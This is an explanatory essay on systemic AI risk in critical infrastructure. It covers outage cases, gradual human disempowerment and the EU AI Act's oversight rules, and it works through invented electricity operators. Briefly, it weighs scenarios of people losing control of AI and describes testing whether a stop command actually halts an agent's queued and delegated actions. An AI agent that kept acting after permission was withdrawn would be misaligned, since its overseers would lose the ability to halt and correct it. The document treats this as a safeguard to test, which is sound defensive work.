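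They find similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, so these figures reflect early adoption better than current use. The 2024 survey of UK financial firms fits the same pattern, as it found very few fully autonomous AI applications.

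Narayanan and Kapoor explain why safety slows adoption with the example of a tool made by the company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. But hospitals were already using the tool when the problem came to light, so the example also counts against their argument.

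They consider gradual harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy far more important than an AI takeover, though unlikely to end civilisation. They note that Kasirzadeh's scenario depends largely on attackers, whereas they worry about companies and governments that use AI for ordinary purposes.

Kapoor and Narayanan's preferred defence is resilience. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), defines it as "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". They acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it, that hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that governments have invested too little in resilience. If so, slow adoption gives society time to prepare, but much of the preparation has yet to happen.

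### Where the positions part

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a country with lax safety rules to suffer most of its own accidents, which gives it a reason to tighten the rules. They compare AI with nuclear power, where local accidents caused a strong backlash. But harm can also cross borders. Chernobyl's fallout crossed much of Europe, and Cloudflare's faulty file produced error pages for visitors around the world. Most failures stay small, as in the power line records that Dobson and colleagues analysed, but the few that spread can cause most of the damage. People who expect failures to stay local and people who worry about them spreading can therefore cite the same records. None of the cloud outages came close to the second level.

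They also disagree about whether people will still have a fallback when they need one. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, according to a 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre. A company whose staff had never done this would probably have taken longer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and workers may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to replace it. The fallback would then start to disappear before the AI arrived, and experienced staff can lose their skills too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Such jobs would preserve a fallback only if they included practice without the AI.

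Institutions sometimes learn from small failures. After the flash crash of 2010, US regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares. But the Australian government kept averaging incomes under Robodebt after tribunals ruled against the practice. Narayanan and Kapoor offer an explanation by comparing transport with social media. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, while researchers still dispute what harm social media has done. By this reasoning, institutions should learn more from blackouts than from a slow loss of human influence, which has no obvious date or culprit.

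In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that scenarios of gradual decline underestimate people's ability to resist. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes risks worse but not feedback that limits them, such as political movements, strikes or changes in public opinion. The criticism is largely fair, although Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries. In her account, when citizens resist surveillance, the government increases it. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before any such AI exists. Resistance might therefore stop the gradual decline but still cause a different crisis.

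The remaining disagreement is about repair. AI already helps defenders find software flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google has built language models into its testing tools to do this. But finding a flaw before an attack is different from restoring a service afterwards, and we lack good data on whether AI shortens outages. AI can't help at all if it needs the failed network to run. Otherwise, the gain probably depends on what takes up most of the outage. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the original fault took up only 18% of the time. Halving that would have shortened the outage by 9% directly, and perhaps by more because fewer leases would have expired. In Puerto Rico, crews had to replace poles and lines, which faster diagnosis would hardly have sped up.

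### What the claims rest on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leaves these disagreements open. It treats effects on jobs and human autonomy as systemic risks and describes the evidence on both as early. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Policymakers face what it calls an evidence dilemma: they may act too early on weak evidence or wait until it is too late. The report recommends building resilience because safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

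The main claims about severity have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long power cuts kill far more people than short ones | Data from real outages | Storms also kill people in other ways |
| Connected networks can collapse suddenly | Mathematical models | The models leave out repairs and batteries |
| AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous | Data up to 2024, and an analogy with electricity for later years | Adoption could speed up |
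| Accumulated disruptions can make a shock irreversible | A thought experiment, and an analogy with climate change | Nobody has measured the thresholds |
| States that need people less will serve them less | An economic argument, and an analogy with oil states | Researchers dispute the effect of oil |
| AI will shorten repairs | An analogy with finding software flaws | Repairs often need physical work |

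An assessor should not present a figure from the first row and a scenario from the fourth as equally certain. But a claim supported by analogy may still be true, and data about past outages cannot rule out a kind of failure that has never happened.

### Stating severity without a false probability

Kasirzadeh notes that people sometimes define risk as probability times consequence. If an AI gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital can estimate the 1% from thousands of consultations, but we don't have records of thousands of civilisations from which to estimate the probability of a civilisation-wide failure.

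Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show that it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected the limits of their measurements, and later observations settled whether it would hit. Someone who reads only that a system has "a 3% chance of collapse" can't tell whether the 3% comes from past frequencies or from ignorance.

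The assessor can instead write each scenario as a condition, giving the recovery time, the reserve that decides the outcome and the assumption behind it. For the four invented electricity operators, this might produce the following table:

| Scenario | Time to restore | Deciding reserve | Level | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The January shortage | 3 hours | Telephone batteries, 4 hours | Costly outage | Dispatchers find more power before the batteries run out |
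| Blackout in all four regions, equipment intact | 1 to 3 days | Hospital fuel, 4 days | Costly outage, with some deaths | Crews can restart the power stations without the telephone network |
| Blackout with damaged transformers | 3 to 12 weeks | Hospital fuel, 4 days | Disaster with many deaths | Fuel deliveries do not arrive |
| The same damage in every country at once | Unknown | Spare parts, skilled crews and food stocks | Possibly a lasting loss | No country can help another, and people cannot rebuild the industries they need |

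The second scenario resembles the blackout in Spain and Portugal, and the third resembles what happened in Puerto Rico. The fourth has no precedent, and the assessor should say so plainly. If records show how often an event occurs, such as storms bringing down power lines, the report should give that frequency and the number of years the records cover.

If the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, the assessor should not average them. Suppose engineers now think the restart in the second scenario could take from two to ten days. Reporting only the average of six days would hide the most important fact for managers, that the outage becomes a disaster if it lasts longer than four days and no fuel arrives. The operators can test the estimates by having crews practise a restart with the telephones switched off.

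No list of scenarios will be complete. In a 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that some harms from AI companions surprised most observers, while many predictions of AI manipulating elections did not come true. The assessor can partly avoid relying on such predictions by asking what would happen if the power were off for a day, a week or a month, since hospital fuel runs out after four days whether a cyberattack or a storm caused the outage.

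Gradual disempowerment needs a different measure because it can happen without any service failing. The assessor can compare how long people would need to learn to take charge again with how long the organisation could manage in the meantime. Suppose A's forecast supplier closes, retired dispatchers can fill in for 6 months, and new ones need 18 months of training. A would have no qualified dispatchers for a year, so it already depends on the AI in a way it could not quickly reverse.

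For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These figures could show that people are losing influence, but not when the loss would become irreversible.

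## Choosing measures that limit and contain failures

An organisation has to decide which tasks to automate and how much reserve to hold before it puts the AI into service. If the invented operator A lost its forecast supplier and had no qualified dispatchers for a year, it could not shorten that gap by buying anything afterwards. Stop buttons and fallbacks matter once something has gone wrong. Remedies aimed at reviewers reduce the number of errors that get through, while system-level measures limit the harm from the errors that remain.

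### Keeping a task manual

People keep a skill most surely by using it, so an organisation can leave a task to them on some or all days and let the AI check their work afterwards. This gives up part of what the AI saves. In the invented example, a dispatcher who works without the program needs the old reserve of 100 MW, which is 40 MW more than with the program and costs an extra $4,000 a day. If A's dispatchers schedule by hand one day in ten, this costs A about $146,000 a year.

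RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) proposes a reserve with paid training places, incentives for experienced staff to stay, regular recertification and drills. It uses COBOL to show what can happen when a skill disappears. Many US government systems still run on this old programming language, which few people now learn. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits going. RAND admits that a reserve is inefficient and expects markets to provide too little of this redundancy. The COBOL case shows that a shortage can arise, but not how large a reserve should be. COBOL also changes slowly, while the power grid might change so much in ten years that a reservist trained on today's grid would not recognise it.

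Few organisations can afford to keep every task manual. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed their protocol to pick out the roles worth keeping. Their score for tacit knowledge is one of five gates, which a role has to pass in order before an organisation automates it:

1. Automation has a net benefit of at least 15%. Otherwise a person keeps the role.
2. The risk of losing tacit knowledge scores below 0.70. Otherwise a person keeps the role.
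3. The loss of resilience scores below 0.70. Otherwise a person keeps the role.
4. Regulatory exposure scores below 0.70. Otherwise the AI does the work and a person supervises.
5. The damage to trust scores below 0.70. Otherwise the AI assists and a person decides.

A weighted average of the four risk scores must also stay below 0.60, so that several moderate risks together can trigger supervision.

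Nobody has validated these weights and thresholds. The lab's own experts agreed on them in early 2026, for financial services only. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol's results with past automation decisions but have no findings yet, and they have not measured whether two assessors would rate the same role alike. They tested four made-up roles and found that raising the threshold by 14% would not change any of the outcomes. So the four scores are not close to 0.70, but the test doesn't show that 0.70 is the right threshold.

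The part of the resilience score that covers detecting new kinds of threat seems to be reversed. One example is a role that has no manual backup, can be out of action for an hour at most, supports three automated systems and passes a fifth of its cases to a person. The published formula gives this role 0.73 if it does not detect new kinds of threat, so a person keeps it, but only 0.56 if it does, so it passes the gate for automation. The protocol would therefore make it easier to automate the role that detects new threats, which is probably the one an organisation most needs to keep.

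The protocol also issues an "automation debt" warning when AI does at least 80% of the work in a process, measured by time, unless regulation requires human involvement in at least one step. A bank could automate four of the five steps in a loan application without a warning because the law requires a person at the fifth. That person might not know how to do the other four. An assessor can use the protocol's questions about experience, training time and manual backup, but shouldn't base the decision on the total score.

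### Setting reserve limits for the whole system

A reserve floor is the minimum reserve that every part of a system has to hold, based on what all the parts would need at once. For the four invented operators, the floor calculated earlier is 90 MW each. At $100 per megawatt per day, the additional 30 MW costs each operator about $1.1 million a year. An operator that secretly ignored the floor would save this money and could still borrow from its neighbours, so someone has to inspect the reserves and penalise operators that fall short.

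The US president's science advisers, PCAST, instead recommend performance goals that define "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. Such a goal might be that every hospital and telephone exchange has power within two hours. Operators could meet it with spare power stations, batteries or contracts with factories that agree to switch off, whichever is cheapest. This kind of goal is harder to check than a number of megawatts, because only a test or a real emergency can confirm that it has been met.

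Reserves can also turn out to be unavailable when they are needed. In February 2021 Texas appeared to have enough generating capacity for the winter, but extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies at the same time, and millions of people lost power. People may also treat the floor as untouchable. In 2020 regulators urged banks to draw on capital they had set aside for a crisis, but some banks hesitated. A floor therefore needs a rule about who may use the reserve and when.

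### Staging changes and keeping a way back

In a staged change, an organisation gives a new version to a small group first and waits before continuing. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for such updates.

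Staged rollouts work best against faults that appear quickly. If a defect affects one machine in 10,000 each day, a test group of 100 machines has a 1% chance of revealing it in a day and about a 26% chance in a month. Microsoft's defective gateway fix ran for over three months before it caused the outage of November 2026. Similarly, testing a forecasting program from April to September doesn't show how it will perform in January. Delaying an update also leaves known security flaws open. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, an industry announcement, recommends staged rollouts but adds that inaction also carries risk.

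Rollback means returning to the previous version. In CrowdStrike's case, it stopped new crashes but did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to fix many of them by hand. Rollback can also make a failure worse. In August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began to send unwanted orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff responded by removing the new software from the seven servers, which activated the old code there too.

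People's habits and skills are harder to roll back than software. In *Load-Bearing*, the Carnegie Endowment's agenda for AI in critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want operators and governments to act before reversing course becomes too expensive. They expect AI to displace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to step in, and note that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. As a precedent, they cite the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

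Pendleton and colleagues are right about timing for anything that disappears through disuse. A utility can keep its old forecasting method running beside the AI fairly cheaply, but would find it much harder to rebuild after the people who understood it had left. It is less certain how little time remains, because Narayanan and Kapoor found that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Pendleton and colleagues also think that AI investment has enough momentum to cover the cost of resilience. But the companies that profit from AI may not be the ones that lose when a utility fails, and RAND's doubts about markets apply here too. Pendleton and colleagues also understate the risk at banks when they contrast a bank, where a faulty model might send an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where the power might go out. A fault in a widely used lending or trading model could do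 far more harm than an unneeded alert.

### Capping what automated actions can do

Knight's faulty software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares built up, but had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders.

A cap makes such a limit automatic. The harm from a faulty program is roughly:

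actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it × harm per action

If an AI agent changes ten network settings a minute and staff take half an hour to notice that the changes are wrong, they will have 300 settings to correct. A cap of ten changes an hour would reduce that to five. A second cap can limit the changes to, for example, one region or 1% of customers.

The cap also slows useful actions. If a storm requires 300 changes, the capped agent needs 30 hours, so someone must be able to raise the cap in an emergency. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, recommends an "authority budget" that sets out what an agent may read, change, send or spend and who has to approve it. These permissions should expire at a fixed time, such as the end of a maintenance period, and any task the agent delegates should have the same limits.

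Caps on individual agents fail when nobody checks the total they allow. Ten agents that can each make ten changes an hour can together make 100. Similarly, each of the data centres that disconnected from the US grid together in July 2024 had acted in a way that was reasonable for a single customer. Tsipursky's proposals are untested opinions, but Knight's losses are good evidence for an automatic limit.

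### Isolating parts and breaking circuits

Isolation keeps a failure inside the part of the system where it began, and a circuit breaker isolates a part automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in April 2025, automatic protection cut their lines to France, and nearly all the rest of Europe kept its power. Power from France and Morocco later helped restart the Spanish grid, so permanent separation would have made the recovery harder.

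Permanent separation is also expensive. Each of the four invented regions needs to survive the loss of a 150 MW power station. Separately, they would need 150 MW of spare capacity each, or 600 MW in total, while together they can share 240 MW. Breakers let them share this capacity in normal operation and disconnect when a failure could spread.

But the load a breaker cuts off moves elsewhere. Early on 28 September 2003, a line carrying power from Switzerland towards Italy disconnected after its current jumped to a tree. The power moved to other lines and overloaded one of them. Swiss operators telephoned Italy to ask it to reduce its imports, and Italy cut them by about 300 MW, which was not enough. The second line failed 24 minutes after the first, and the remaining connections to Italy tripped within seconds. Nearly the whole country lost power, even though each breaker had protected its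 own line.

People can also react to a circuit breaker before it triggers. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, probably in part because many investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the rule that week.

Before installing a breaker, an assessor should ask where the load will go when it opens and whether there is room for that load. Someone also needs to test the breaker while several others are open. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the automatic health checks worked like breakers and made the failure worse.

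### Giving named people the authority to stop

A stop rule names a person and a deputy who may halt the AI without asking anyone else. They can decide by comparing the cost of stopping with the expected cost of the failure. If stopping costs $50,000 and would prevent a $5 million failure, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 1%. Most stops near that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, so managers have to accept false alarms in advance.

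How much control people need depends on the task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on robots and other AI with a physical body in critical infrastructure, describes four ways to divide control between people and AI. The last column applies them to the invented operator A.

| Mode | What people do | Suggested use | At A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing during routine operation | Actions that take milliseconds | Keeping supply and demand in balance from second to second |
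| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt if necessary | Steady operation and maintenance | Drones that inspect power lines |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service | Switching a district back on |
| Human in command | Set goals and limits | Crises | Deciding which districts lose power first |

The scheme helps identify tasks where a person is nominally in charge but has no real control. It is conceptual, and Sharma and Pursiainen have not tested it on a working system. Their criteria can also conflict. A spreading power failure requires action within milliseconds, which favors full automation, but its consequences are severe enough to call for human approval. They respond that a system may have to switch between modes, but switching is dangerous if the person taking over has not been following events. Drawing on standards from the International Organization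 for Standardization (ISO), they accept high autonomy only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. They don't explain how to measure whether people can do this in time, which a timed drill would show.

Stopping the AI may leave nobody running the service. Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026) distinguishes human override from operational fallback. A's dispatcher can switch off the forecasting program at once, but that doesn't help if the shift can no longer prepare a schedule by hand quickly enough.

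A stop command may also fail to stop everything. Tsipursky describes a test in which an employee gives an agent several harmless simulated changes, including an account update that waits in a queue and a message to a supplier. The employee withdraws permission halfway through. Someone else then checks whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, because a green light on the screen is weak evidence that they did.

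### Rehearsing without the AI

A rehearsal tests both the stop and the fallback. According to Mail & Guardian, a control room should sometimes work with part of its AI unavailable, so that operators learn which decisions slow down, which need extra approval and which operations they have to suspend. Starting in a simulator is safest because a live test can cause an accident, as it did at Chernobyl, where the reactor exploded during a safety test.

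A day of scheduling by hand costs A $4,000 in extra reserve, so four drills a year cost $16,000. But if A has five crews, each would practise only once every 15 months. Giving every crew a drill each quarter would cost $80,000 a year.

Evidence that such drills shorten real outages is mostly indirect. Ukrainian staff restored power by hand within hours in 2015, partly because they still knew how. When ransomware hit the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, some plants kept running under manual operation, although output in the worst-hit division fell to about half at first. These cases show that manual operation can work, but not how much practice it takes.

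Drills often test easier conditions than a real failure would bring. The organisation announces them in advance, chooses a quiet afternoon and leaves the telephones on. Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* warns that governance which looks sound on paper depends on staff, infrastructure and administrative chains, which are often the first to weaken under stress. At A, the person with authority to stop the AI might be at home with no telephone service. A realistic drill would make a few people and connections unavailable along with the AI.

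### What EU law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act turns some of these measures into legal duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the article on human oversight. Providers have to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves strangely
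- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act does not forbid full automation.

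These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them; it entered into force on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and safety components in electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

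It is unclear whether A's forecasting program would be covered. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, and give water-pressure monitoring as an example. A could argue that its program only saves money, but a regulator could answer that a bad forecast leads to power cuts.

Compliance also leaves large gaps. A provider can warn reviewers about automation bias without showing that they resist it, and training did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from it. Article 14 requires a safe stop, but does not require that anyone be able to run the service afterwards. Other EU laws require operators of essential services to plan for continuity, so an assessor has to consider both sets of duties together and add evidence from drills and seeded-error tests.

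### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but only for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, meaning into products that other companies build on the model. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

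By this definition, the four invented operators have no systemic risk from AI, because their forecasting programs are not general-purpose models. One wrong temperature feed can still cause shortages in every region.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) criticises the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. It concludes that a risk probably counts as "specific" to those models only if it is significantly greater in them than in others. One study it cites found that GPT-3.5 invented 40% of its references and GPT-4 29%. If newer models make up fewer facts, invented facts are hard to describe as a risk specific to advanced models, however many people read them. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if just as many organisations still depend on it.

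They would judge systemic risk by four criteria: the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it is irreversible, and whether complex connections let it spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which it can arise. All but one apply to the invented operators:

| Level | What goes wrong | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many organisations depend on one model | A, B and C use the same forecasting program |
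| Several models | Separate models fail together | All four programs use the same temperatures |
| Model and platform | An online platform spreads or amplifies the AI's output | None |
| Model and institution | An institution builds the AI into important decisions | The operators size their reserves to the AI's usual errors |

This framework is much better than the Act's definition for finding risks, but it is less useful for deciding what to regulate. Hacker and colleagues test it on discrimination, invented facts and environmental damage, and conclude that all three can be systemic. They do not say how large a harm must be or whether a risk must meet all four criteria, so a regulator could class almost any widespread harm as systemic.

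Hacker and colleagues partly answer this by separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of whom to regulate. Lawmakers could accept that a small model can cause systemic harm and still impose the heaviest duties only on large developers, for example to spare small firms. They would also drop the requirement of an impact on the EU market, since a loss of fundamental rights may not show up in market figures.

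### Three measures for the four operators

Suppose the four invented operators are considering a shared reserve floor of 90 MW, a second forecast supplier for A, and quarterly drills without the AI. The second supplier uses its own weather data, which it would need in order to help on an evening like the one in January. A always schedules for the higher of its two forecasts. The supplier charges $100,000 a year, and the higher forecasts add an average of 10 MW to A's schedule, which costs another $365,000.

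| | Shared floor | Second forecast for A | Drills for every crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $1.1 million for each operator | $465,000 in total | $80,000 for each operator |
| January evening, all forecasts 80 MW too low | Prevents the shortage, with 10 MW to spare in each region | Prevents it, because A can lend its 60 MW to the other three | No help if dispatchers use the same temperatures |
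| Heatwave, all regions 90 MW short | Prevents the shortage, with nothing to spare | No help if neither program has learned from such heat | No help |
| First supplier offline at the scheduling deadline | No help | A still has a forecast, but B and C do not | All three can schedule by hand if they finish in 55 minutes |

The floor prevents both shortages but may cost too much. Together the operators would pay $4.4 million a year for 120 MW, or $44 million per heatwave if one comes every ten years. If a heatwave would otherwise leave customers 120 MW short for three hours, the floor prevents the loss of 360 megawatt-hours at about $122,000 each. British planners have valued a lost megawatt-hour at about £17,000.

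The floor looks much better if it applies only on the 30 days a year when extreme demand is most likely. It then costs $3.6 million between heatwaves, or $10,000 per megawatt-hour. If the operators rely on the shared weather service to pick those days, they may lower the floor on a day when that service is wrong, so they should also use A's second source of temperatures.

The 30-day floor would cost each operator $90,000 a year. Adding drills for every crew and an equal share of A's second forecast brings the total to about $286,000. Cutting the reserve from 100 to 60 MW saves each operator $1.46 million, so each would keep about 80% of that saving.

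The telephone network is the weak point of this package. Region A's second forecast helps the other three regions only if their dispatchers can arrange by telephone to borrow A's power, and the telephone exchange's batteries may run out an hour before a crew can repair the substation that powers it. Another hour of battery would probably help the four regions more than a third forecast supplier.
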